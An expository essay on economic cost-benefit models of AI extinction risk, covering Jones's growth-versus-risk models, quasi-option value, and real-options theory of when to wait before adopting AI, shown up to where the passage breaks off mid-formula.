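# Learning, Irreversibility and the Value of Waiting in Economic Models of AI Risk

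## One-shot models of AI risk and what they leave out

Economic models of AI risk weigh the faster growth that advanced artificial intelligence may bring against the chance that it causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a measure of how much people gain from being richer, a probability of disaster, and a *planner*, an imaginary single decision-maker who chooses for the whole of society. Economists use the planner to work out what would be best for everyone before they turn to what companies and governments actually do.

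Several of the best-known models are *one-shot*, or static, meaning that the planner decides about AI once and cannot revise the decision in light of later evidence. In a *sequential* model, the planner decides in stages, and each decision can depend on what has been learned so far. Critics of the one-shot models point out that extinction is permanent, while knowledge of how dangerous AI is may still improve. Whether those two facts justify going slower depends on details that one-shot models leave out.

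### Jones's simple model

A much-discussed one-shot model comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Society has an AI that makes the economy grow at rate g, say 10% a year, for as long as it runs. Running it also brings a danger of extinction, δ per year. The planner picks a single number, T, the time for which the AI runs. Consumption per person rises from c0 to

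c = c0·e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity survives is

S(T) = e^(−δT).

The δ in this formula is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a year over 40 years gives a 33% chance of extinction rather than 40%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

Jones calls the model "essentially static" and describes T as the intensity of AI use, though T looks like a length of time. All the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors consume c forever after.

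The planner also needs a utility function u(c), a number for how good life is at consumption level c, with death counted as zero. The planner then chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT)·u(c0·e^(gT)).

Strictly, Jones multiplies this by the number of people and divides it by the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Both are the same on each side of the trade-off, so neither affects the choice, and the planner's impatience doesn't matter. The model does not include delay, so it also leaves out any loss from waiting.

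Now let the AI run slightly longer. The expected loss is δ·u(c), the hazard rate times everything the survivors would have enjoyed. The expected gain is g·c·u′(c), the extra consumption times u′(c), which is what one more unit of consumption is worth to somebody who already has c. At the best T the loss equals the gain, and dividing both by δ·c·u′(c) leaves

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

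The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops the AI once v reaches g/δ. If v starts above g/δ, the planner never runs the AI.

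How fast v rises depends on *relative risk aversion*, written gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When gamma is 1, utility is logarithmic and rises slowly but without limit as consumption grows. When gamma is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume.

Take log utility and a hazard rate of 1%. Then g/δ is 10, so v has to go from 6 to 10. Under log utility v rises one for one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, about 55, which takes 40 years. With gamma at 2, v rises in a straight line with consumption (v = 7c − 1, if today's consumption is 1) and gets to 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. Jones tabulated the results for 10% growth:

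| Gamma | Hazard rate per year | Years of AI use | Consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 1% | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. The same planner would not switch the AI on at all if the risk of extinction were 2% a year. Jones describes the hazard rates in both cases as "completely made up" and says the real range of uncertainty surely includes both.

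The model also leaves out growth that would happen without AI. Houlden's plain-language account of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes an extension in which the economy grows at 2% a year outside the period of AI use. In the case where this mattered most, the best length for that period fell from 37 years to 15.

### A single decision to adopt

The later pages of Jones's paper contain a richer model in which consumption, population and discounting all run through time. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year for ever. With AI it grows at 10%, or goes straight to infinity (a "singularity"), and AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The price is a one-time probability δ that everybody dies at the moment of adoption. If U stands for total discounted welfare, the planner adopts as long as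 δ is below the cutoff

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

These are the cutoffs, the largest one-time extinction risks that the planner would accept:

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With gamma at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because utility is already near its ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because the gain and the danger are both measured in years of life and the gain does not run into that ceiling. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future, widens the gap. In the singularity case with gamma at 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, and raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death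 rate.

Time passes in this model, but only after the choice. The planner can adopt today or never.

The symbol δ also changes meaning between the two models. In the simple model it is a *state hazard*, a danger that accrues with time spent at a capability level, so every further year of running the AI adds to the risk. In the adoption model it is a *step hazard*, a danger that accrues with each advance to a higher level, so a society adds nothing to its risk by pausing between advances.

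### Danger that comes late

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, gave the danger a richer timetable. They consider AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions in society. Extinction may follow at once, at a known later date, or at random under a hazard rate that mounts as the economy grows. Their planner compares total welfare with and without such an AI. In their baseline, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI lifts growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner then accepts the AI

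- if extinction is certain, only when it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover;
- if the risk is a single one at the moment of takeover, only when it is below 0.28%;
- if there is a 0.003% risk at takeover and a further risk of extinction 50 years on, because nobody can correct the AI's goals any more, only when that later risk is below 1.2%;
- if the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, never.

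The starkest conclusions have been drawn from the 0.28% figure, which is very sensitive to the choice of utility function. With log utility and everything else the same, it rises to 45%. The 0.28% is also far below Jones's cutoffs of several percent, mostly because the two papers value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare minimum of consumption, and their thresholds are consistent with present-day consumption of roughly 47,000 times that minimum. At a gamma of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. If Jones's value is used in the same comparison, with the same growth and discount rates, the tolerable risk is about 16%.

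Economists also disagree about the value of gamma. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, where most estimates of individual risk aversion lie. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, instead draws on studies of how the value of life rises with income in his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). Those studies imply a gamma of only about 0.3 to 0.8, and utility has no upper bound when gamma is below 1.

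Although the timing of the danger varies, the planner decides only once, as in Jones's adoption model, by comparing AI with no AI at a single moment. If the hazard rate starts to rise thirty years later, the planner can do nothing about it. Growiec and Prettner give the planner one decision because they expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. Irreversibility explains why the planner has no second decision after a takeover, but not why there should be only one before it.

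### Spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took the development of AI as given and calculated how much of its income society should spend on making AI safer. An agent splits this period's income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, the agent faces a one-time risk of extinction that is smaller the more it has spent on safety. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year of the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

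The agent in Jones's model makes a single spending decision before the risk arrives, so it learns nothing. Jones accounts for uncertainty by running ten million simulations with randomly drawn parameters (the starting risk, for example, is anywhere between 0 and 2%). Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in a third of the runs. But within each run the agent knows the true parameters and spends accordingly, so the 8.1% is an average over well-informed agents. A government that does not know whether it faces a risk of 0.1% or 2% has to set one budget now, and would presumably change it when it found out more.

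### No learning, and no way back

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman were early to make this criticism. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), they wrote that Jones's paper and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) "do not feature learning about risks over time". In their own model, society adopts a technology sector by sector as evidence comes in. Aschenbrenner's model does change over time, with danger rising as consumption grows and society shifting resources towards safety, but its planner never learns anything new. Lashkari made the same criticism of both of Jones's papers, which he represented as a single problem of "static expected utility maximization". He objected that in reality decisions to adopt AI and information about a likely disaster unfold together.

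Jones's table allows a rough estimate of the value of learning the hazard rate before deciding how long to run the AI. Suppose the planner has log utility and thinks hazard rates of 1% and 2% are equally likely. If the planner must choose the running time T once, Jones's formula gives about seven and a half years, with a doubling of consumption and an 11% chance of extinction. That run is more than thirty years too short if the true rate is 1%, and the AI should not run at all if it is 2%. The expected gain over having no AI is 0.6% of welfare, compared with 5.9% if the planner could discover the true rate before choosing. The 5.9% assumes free and perfect information, which is the most favourable case.

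The even odds in this example are a *prior*, the probability the planner gives to a claim before taking account of new evidence. The probability afterwards is the *posterior*. If the AI runs for 40 years and nobody dies, the posterior for the more dangerous rate drops from 50% to about 40%, because survival was somewhat more likely under the safer rate. This is weak evidence. Even if the planner could reconsider every year, the best plan would still be to stop after seven and a half years if survival were the only news. The planner can work out in advance what to believe in year seven if everyone is still alive, and if everyone has died, nobody is left to decide. So adding more decision dates to Jones's model is not enough to answer the criticism. The planner needs some other kind of evidence, such as laboratory results or accidents that people survive, early enough to act on it.

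The other half of the criticism concerns *irreversibility*, the property of a choice or event that later choices cannot undo. Both of Jones's AI-use models treat extinction as permanent, and the planner counts the loss of everyone's future. But they leave out an asymmetry between the options. A society that adopts a lethal AI cannot reverse the decision, while a society that declines can still adopt next year. The adoption model instead treats declining as permanent, which makes it look worse than it is and so raises the risk that seems acceptable. With gamma at 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9%, so an AI with a 4.8% chance of killing everyone passes the test, but only because it is slightly better than never having AI. It would fail if the alternative were waiting a year with a modest prospect of learning whether the danger is real.

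Waiting can also help by allowing time for *safety progress*, meaning work that lowers the danger itself. This is easily confused with the benefit of information, which changes only the planner's estimate of the danger and may raise that estimate. In the conclusion of the 2023 paper, Jones says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered, and lists this among the analysis's omissions. Houlden added safety progress to the simple model, with a six-month pause that cuts the hazard rate from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on gamma, the discount rate and the size of the cut, the pause raised welfare by as much as 3.3% or lowered it by around 0.4%. But the planner in that exercise knows from the start exactly what the pause will achieve, so nothing that happens during the six months could lead the planner to extend it or call it off. Models in which the planner chooses a launch date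 while safety improves can share this feature.

The one-shot models are still useful despite these limits. Jones's stated aim was to bring out the economic forces involved, and he did not offer the models as a guide to policy. Lashkari, despite his objections, praised the spending paper as "admirably bold" and its analysis as simple and transparent. A planner who waits and learns will still eventually have to trade growth against survival, and the answer will still depend on gamma, on the value of a year of life and on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones says calculations like these apply once the risk cannot go any lower. Adding learning has so far also required leaving something out. To keep their model tractable, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that society is risk-neutral, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. Their model therefore omits the curvature of utility, which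 moves Jones's answer from 40 years of AI to four and a half.

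## Why an irreversible choice should wait for information

Environmental economists worked out how irreversibility and learning interact half a century ago, while studying threats to wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental harm lowers its net benefits in some important cases, and that an efficient policy will then restrict the project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average take irreversible steps more often than they should. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted to making the same mistake as these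 planners, along with generations of other analysts.

### Two periods and a forest

The standard version of the argument has two periods. In the first, a planner either preserves a tract of wild land or develops it. News then arrives about what the land is worth in each use. A planner who preserved the land can still choose either use in the second period, but one who developed it cannot undo the development, whatever the news.

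Suppose the land is a forest that could become farmland. The numbers in this example are made up and in millions of dollars. Clearing the forest now earns 10 in the first period, and preserving it earns nothing. In the second period, the farmland is worth 100, while the forest is worth 200 if its plants yield a useful drug and 20 if they don't. The chance of a useful drug is 40%, so the forest's average value is 92.

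| First-period choice | Expected total if no news is coming | Expected total if news is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest | 110 | 110 |
| Preserve it | 100 | 140 |

Clearing the forest now is worth 110 whether or not news is coming, because the planner cannot act on news once the forest is gone. If no news is coming, a planner who preserves the forest will clear it in the second period anyway, since clearing it then is worth 100 and keeping it is worth 92 on average. Waiting would therefore only lose the first period's 10. But if news is coming, the planner can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 200 and clear it otherwise. That plan is worth 140 on average, which is 30 more than clearing now.

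Arrow and Fisher's term *quasi-option value* means the extra worth of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the planner has to make it. It is the gain from planning to use the later information over planning as if none will come, for a planner who has preserved the land. In the example it is 140 − 100, or 40. More generally, let P and D be the second-period values of preserving and developing, and let E stand for the average over everything the news might be. Then

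QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is the average value the planner gets by choosing the better use after each possible piece of news. The second is the value of whichever use is better on average. The first term is at least as large as the second, because a planner who receives news can always ignore it. The two are equal, and the quasi-option value is zero, when no possible news would change the decision.

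The argument depends on irreversibility. If the planner could turn farmland back into forest at no cost, clearing now would be worth 150, which is the 10 from the first period plus the same 140. The planner would then do best to clear the forest now and restore it later if clearing proved to be a mistake.

The case for waiting also depends on how information arrives. Arrow and Fisher assumed *learning by waiting*, in which evidence comes with time or laboratory work, whether or not anyone develops the land. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended this assumption as usual for environmental harm, since biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties while its habitat is intact. They accepted that the argument for waiting does not carry over to *learning by doing*, in which evidence comes only from developing the land or, for a technology, from building or using it.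 Learning by doing strengthens the case for some development now.

Going ahead at once is sometimes right, even when waiting would bring new information. If clearing the forest earned 50 in the first period instead of 10, it would be worth 150 in total, against 140 for preserving. Arrow and Fisher also said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that the planner then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

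The quasi-option value in this second case is still 40, although the planner should clear the forest. The economist Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. In a 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had mistaken it for the net advantage of preserving, which can be negative and here is −10. They described quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. Adding 40 to the cost of clearing would lead a planner who ignores the coming news to the right choice, but calculating that tax requires doing the whole analysis with the news included. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, warns against listing this value as one more benefit of the forest, next to timber or recreation.

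### Risk aversion is not the reason

The planner in the forest example is risk-neutral, so a sure 140 and a gamble worth 140 on average count the same. The planner waits because waiting has the higher average payoff, not because of an aversion to uncertainty. Henry's proof also covers risk-neutral planners.

Economists use "option value" for two different concepts, which are easy to confuse. Charles Cicchetti and Freeman introduced the older one in 1971. Fisher explains that it arises from risk aversion, involves no learning over time and can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" arises from learning and is never negative, but many economists have since dropped the "quasi".

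A planner can also be risk-averse. The formula for quasi-option value is the same if P and D are measured in utility instead of dollars, as they would be in Jones's models. Gamma then changes how much is at stake, and so how much the information is worth.

### How it differs from the value of information

Decision theorists had long used a simpler measure, the value of information. It is how much the prospect of news raises the planner's expected result, assuming the planner takes the best first step both with the news and without it. In the original forest example it is 140 − 110, or 30, compared with a quasi-option value of 40. If clearing earns 50 in the first period, the value of information is zero, because the planner clears at once and never uses the news. The quasi-option value is still 40.

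Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, worked out the relation between the two. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information: it measures what the news is worth to somebody who has already decided to keep the choice open. As Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show, it is never less than the ordinary value of information. So a large quasi-option value doesn't establish that waiting is worthwhile, because it leaves out what the planner gives up by waiting. (The OECD chapter attaches the name to the smaller figure, which would be 30 in the forest example.)

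Hanemann also noted that some of these conclusions change when the planner can choose any level of development rather than all or nothing. The prospect of learning can then even justify more development now under some conditions.

Waiting has some value even without news, because a planner who declines to develop today can still develop tomorrow. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, starts from the simplest kind of cost-benefit analysis, which compares developing now with never developing. For the forest these are worth 110 and 92, so development passes the test by 18. But declining today while keeping the option to develop tomorrow is worth 100 even if no news comes. Traeger calls the difference between 100 and 92 the simple option value. Developing now is best only if its advantage over never developing exceeds the sum of both kinds of option value. Here 18 is much less than 40 + 8,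 so the planner should wait.

Jones's adoption model is a test of this now-or-never kind, so it omits both option values.

Fisher and Hanemann calculated quasi-option value in an example based on a real plant, a wild perennial relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. A perennial crop would save farmers from replanting every year. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the plant's habitat would produce any benefit. The expected future benefit of preservation was $0.763 billion, compared with $3.111 billion for developing the land. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so immediate development was justified only if its current-period benefit exceeded that of preservation by at least that much. An analyst who ignored the prospect of learning would have developed the land for any current gain.

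These figures are partly hypothetical, and there is little evidence from real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries.

### An illustration with Jones's numbers

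Jones's simple model can also be extended to estimate roughly how long it would be worth waiting to learn how dangerous AI is. The calculation below is illustrative and is not Jones's own. As before, AI brings 10% growth, and hazard rates of 1% and 2% are equally likely. Welfare is measured per year, on a scale where a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6.

With log utility, a planner who must choose the running time T once and for all maximises

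W(T) = ½(e^(−0.01T) + e^(−0.02T)) · (6 + 0.1T).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, averaged over the two hazard rates, and the second is the survivors' utility. The best T is again about 7.5 years, which gives a value of 6.036, compared with 6 for never using AI.

A planner who learns the hazard rate before choosing gets 10 · e^(−0.4), or 6.703, from the 40-year run if the rate is 1%, and stays at 6 if it is 2%. The average is 6.352, so the gain from AI is 0.352 units instead of 0.036.

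Waiting for the answer postpones this gain. If the news takes D years to arrive and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, waiting is worth

6 + 0.352 · e^(−0.02D).

This exceeds 6.036 for any D up to about 114 years. If the only alternative were to decide today, a planner would therefore prefer to go without AI for more than a century to get a definite answer.

If the answer is only ten years away, the quasi-option value is 0.258. The simple option value, which comes from being able to start the 7.5-year run a decade late, is 0.029. Together they are about eight times the 0.036 that the planner gains from AI by deciding today.

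Gamma changes the stakes dramatically but has little effect on the longest worthwhile wait:

| | Log utility | Gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best running time, deciding once | 7.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Value of deciding once | 6.036 | 6.0045 |
| Value of learning first, with no delay | 6.352 | 6.041 |
| Longest worthwhile wait at a 2% discount rate | 114 years | 110 years |

With gamma at 2, even an AI with the lower hazard rate is not worth running for more than four and a half years. Learning which rate applies therefore adds only about 0.037 units to the value of deciding once, compared with 0.316 under log utility. But the gain from deciding now shrinks by almost the same proportion, and the longest wait depends on the ratio between the two gains, so a planner with gamma at 2 would wait about as long as one with log utility.

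The 114 years should not be taken as an estimate of how long to delay AI, partly because the figure assumes perfect information. If a test instead gives the right answer four times in five, whichever hazard rate is true, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 26 years after a favourable result and leaves it off after an unfavourable one. The value of learning before deciding falls from 6.352 to 6.164, and the longest worthwhile wait falls from 114 years to about 76. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a wrong result leads the planner to run the more dangerous AI, which then kills everyone with a probability of 41%.

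The comparison is also with a planner who can never revise the decision. A planner who can run the AI a little now, stop, and start again after the news has a better option. Suppose a first short spell of AI use brings a benefit of 0.10 units for each year of running. If the hazard rate is 1%, the expected loss is 0.06 and early use is worth 0.04, but only until the news arrives, because the planner would run the AI from then on anyway. If the rate is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12, and the net loss of 0.02 is permanent. At a 2% discount rate, using no AI at all is better only if the news will arrive within about 35 years. This holds for both values of gamma. If the news takes longer, some use now is best even though the planner will learn the truth later. One would expect this kind of change from Hanemann's warning about intermediate levels of development.

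In the illustration, the only downside of waiting is that growth comes later. Jones's simple model has a constant population and does not track who is alive, so society loses only consumption from 114 years without AI. Almost everyone alive today would be dead by then. A planner who cared only about present people would not accept such a wait, and would be even less willing if AI could lengthen their lives. The illustration also leaves out other catastrophes that AI might prevent, and rivals who continue developing AI in the meantime.

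### What is special about extinction

Irreversibility comes in degrees, and it usually applies to only one side of a choice. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, used the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as an example. The United States could preserve them for visitors or tap the hot water to generate electricity. A later legislature can reverse a decision to preserve them, but if power stations run down the underground pressure, no technology will restore Old Faithful.

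They drew a similar distinction between losing one animal and losing the last breeding pair of its species. The rest of the population can replace one animal, but when the last pair dies, the genetic information needed to produce more is lost.

Human extinction is more final than either of these losses. A planner who wrongly clears a forest is still there in the second period, has the income from the farmland, and can use the experience to protect other forests. Extinction removes the planner and the later decisions. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture at the University of Tasmania, models this by multiplying each future year's utility by a survival term. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption for a while but leaves this term at 1, whereas extinction sets it to zero permanently and so eliminates all later welfare.

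Jones's models already count this loss, but they leave out the fact that the lost future contains decisions as well as consumption. Just before learning the hazard rate, the log-utility planner has prospects worth 6.352 units a year, although life at the time is worth only 6, because the planner is about to make a well-informed choice. Any gamble with human survival before then puts the larger value at risk. A 1% chance of extinction from some other cause would reduce expected value by 0.064 units instead of 0.060.

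This correction is modest, and its size depends on what humanity would do with its later choices. Some writers think those choices are worth far more. According to *Option value*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, members of that movement have used the idea to argue for reducing existential risk. The Australian Treasury lecture describes the philosopher Toby Ord's case for protecting humanity's long-term potential as an argument from the option value of survival. It also cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects future generations to have wiser values than people have now. If they do, extinction would prevent better decisions than any that people could make today. The option is worth less if later generations would misuse their knowledge.

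The permanence of extinction strengthens the case for waiting only because a society that decides not to build an AI can normally build it later. It keeps that option only if nobody else builds the AI first and the society can end its pause when the evidence turns out to be reassuring.

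## Real options: how good the prospects must be before acting

In the forest example, news arrived once, on a known date. More often it arrives gradually, and the planner has to decide when to stop waiting. Economists call the planner's position a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly, irreversible step whenever the planner chooses. Taking the step uses up the option. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

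Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, a firm that builds now can expect a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it can expect $386. So the firm should wait, even though the factory would be worth $1,100 today.

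### The investment trigger

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) presents the standard version with continuous news. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is the usual reference for the theory that grew out of it. In the model, an investor can pay a sunk cost I at any time to get a project worth V. The investor always knows the current value of V, but its future value is uncertain because V moves randomly.

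Suppose the investor plans to act when V first reaches some higher level C. The net gain will then be C − I, but it comes later and so is worth less today. Allowing for this, the plan is worth

(C − I)·(V/C)^β.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much the investor loses by holding out for a higher value. If β is 2, a dollar that arrives when V first doubles is worth 25 cents now. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compared the choice of C to a firm's choice of price. A higher price earns more on each sale but brings fewer sales, and a higher C brings a larger gain but a later one. The best C is the trigger

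V* = [β/(β − 1)]·I.

Beta depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ (the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V) and the payout rate y. The payout rate is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. An investor who waits goes without this income, so y is the cost of waiting. The formula is

β = ½ − (r − y)/σ² + √{[(r − y)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4% and volatility is 20%, roughly that of the stock market, then r − y is zero and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04, or 2. This gives β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, so V* is twice I, and the investor should act only once the project is worth at least double its cost.

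If a project is worth exactly what it costs, an investor gains nothing by investing today. The right to wait and invest once the project's value V has doubled is worth (2 − 1)·(½)², or a quarter of the cost. Waiting for V to rise by half, or to triple, is worth slightly less, about 22% of the cost.

The formula gives these triggers, as multiples of the cost, at an interest rate of 4%:

| Payout rate | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 30% |
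|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 8% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

More uncertainty raises the trigger, even for a risk-neutral investor, because an investor who waits can invest if V rises a lot and decline to if it falls a lot. A higher cost of waiting lowers the trigger. If waiting is extremely costly, the trigger falls to I and the choice is effectively now or never, as in Jones's adoption model.

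The opportunity may also disappear while the investor waits. In an earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) allowed V to drop suddenly to zero and showed that the yearly chance of this adds to the discount rate. In the example above, a 4% yearly chance of such a drop lowers the trigger from 2 to about 1.6.

McDonald and Siegel meant the theory to cover public decisions too. In their opening example, a government should build a canal through Everglades National Park only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

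### The bad news principle

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used the same reasoning to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. He weighed the extra returns from committing early against the information gained by waiting. In the working-paper version, Bernanke (1980), an investor should invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the expected size of a mistake multiplied by the probability that news will reveal the investment to be one.

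This rule does not include possible good news. It illustrates Bernanke's *bad news principle* that, for a given current return, willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the bad news might be. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor who acts now and one who waits for good news both collect the profits that follow it, so those profits cancel out when comparing acting with waiting.

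Pindyck's widget factory shows the effect. If the higher price next year were $250 instead of $150, the expected profit would rise by $500 whether the firm built now or waited, so waiting would still be better by $86. But if the lower price were zero instead of $50, the expected profit from building now would fall to $50, while the expected profit from waiting would stay at $386, so waiting would be better by $336.

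Bernanke also showed that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision.

The bad news principle applies only partly to Jones's adoption model, because the upside affects the cost of delay and so does not cancel out completely from the decision whether to wait. A firm that builds its factory a year late sells widgets at the same price as everyone else, but if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, a society that adopts it a year late is about 8% poorer at every later date.

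This loss may still be small compared with extinction. A rough illustration assumes log utility, Jones's value of life, a 2% discount rate and an AI that either kills everyone on adoption or is safe. A planner who has only one chance to decide, and must do so now, adopts the AI if the chance of extinction is below 36%. If the planner puts that chance at 10% and can wait one year for research that may expose a lethal AI and never raises a false alarm, waiting is better than adopting immediately as long as the research has at least a 9% chance of detecting a lethal AI.

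### Money sunk in prevention

So far the irreversible step has been the one that may do harm, but prevention can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gave the example of coal-burning power companies that have to install scrubbers to clean their emissions. The companies can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring scrubbers. But pollution can also do irreversible damage, and that favors requiring them sooner.

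Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, put numbers on this conflict. Society can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. In ten years the yearly damage per ton will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal odds. At 4% interest, acting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and acting only if the damage is $30, is slightly better still. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer:

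| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Wait | $0.09 billion |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | Act now | $0.16 billion |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 per ton | Wait | $0.51 billion |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost if damage is low | Act now | $0.10 billion |

Longer-lasting pollution and a policy that can be mostly undone both favour acting now. A wider range of possible damage favours waiting. Pindyck called this a "good news principle", because by waiting society avoids the regret of having paid for prevention when the damage turns out to be low.

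The 1998 paper has a version in which the damage per ton changes continuously. An ordinary cost-benefit test would recommend ending emissions once the damage reaches $16 per ton. With a volatility of 20%, β is again 2 and the trigger is $32, so society should wait if the damage is $20. (A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, confirmed this solution but found an error in the version where damage rises with the square of the pollution.)

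In this framework, more uncertainty always delays prevention. Pindyck explained that adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that could kill everyone during that period. Restricting AI does involve some sunk costs, because lifting a pause doesn't recover the growth lost during it. But that justifies delaying restrictions only if a little more AI use would do little harm.

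### How far the theory fits AI extinction

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from management research that not every decision made in stages is a real option. It is one only if the decision-maker has a secure right to act later, a limited loss and a meaningful choice when the time comes. Extinction is not a limited loss, and the other two conditions may also fail.

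An investor in the standard model learns by watching V, much as an oil company watches the price of oil. Companies' revenues may give a planner some idea of AI's benefits, but no market price reveals the probability of extinction. The planner has to estimate it from research, tests and accidents, which may bring little news for years. Volatility in the formula measures how much the estimate is likely to move while the planner waits, so wide disagreement among experts about the danger doesn't by itself justify a high value. If no news about the danger is coming, even great uncertainty about it adds nothing to the trigger.

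Volatility in the standard model also stays constant. The danger of a particular AI system is more like a fixed fact, and evidence about a fixed fact has less effect as it accumulates. Bernanke illustrated this with an urn of black and white marbles, where the share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of success and each new observation adds a marble. With one marble of each colour, a white marble raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, but with 50 of each it raises it only to 50.5%. Investors are therefore more willing to commit when the urn holds many marbles. Similarly, the case for waiting on AI should weaken as evidence accumulates, even if the estimated risk stays the same.

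The limited loss is the next thing to fail. The worst result for an ordinary investor is to lose I. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, added a catastrophe to a model of two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. If π is the probability that the AGI is safe and L is the total loss to both countries if it is not, a planner acting for both should deploy it only when

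V > [I + (1 − π)·L]/π.

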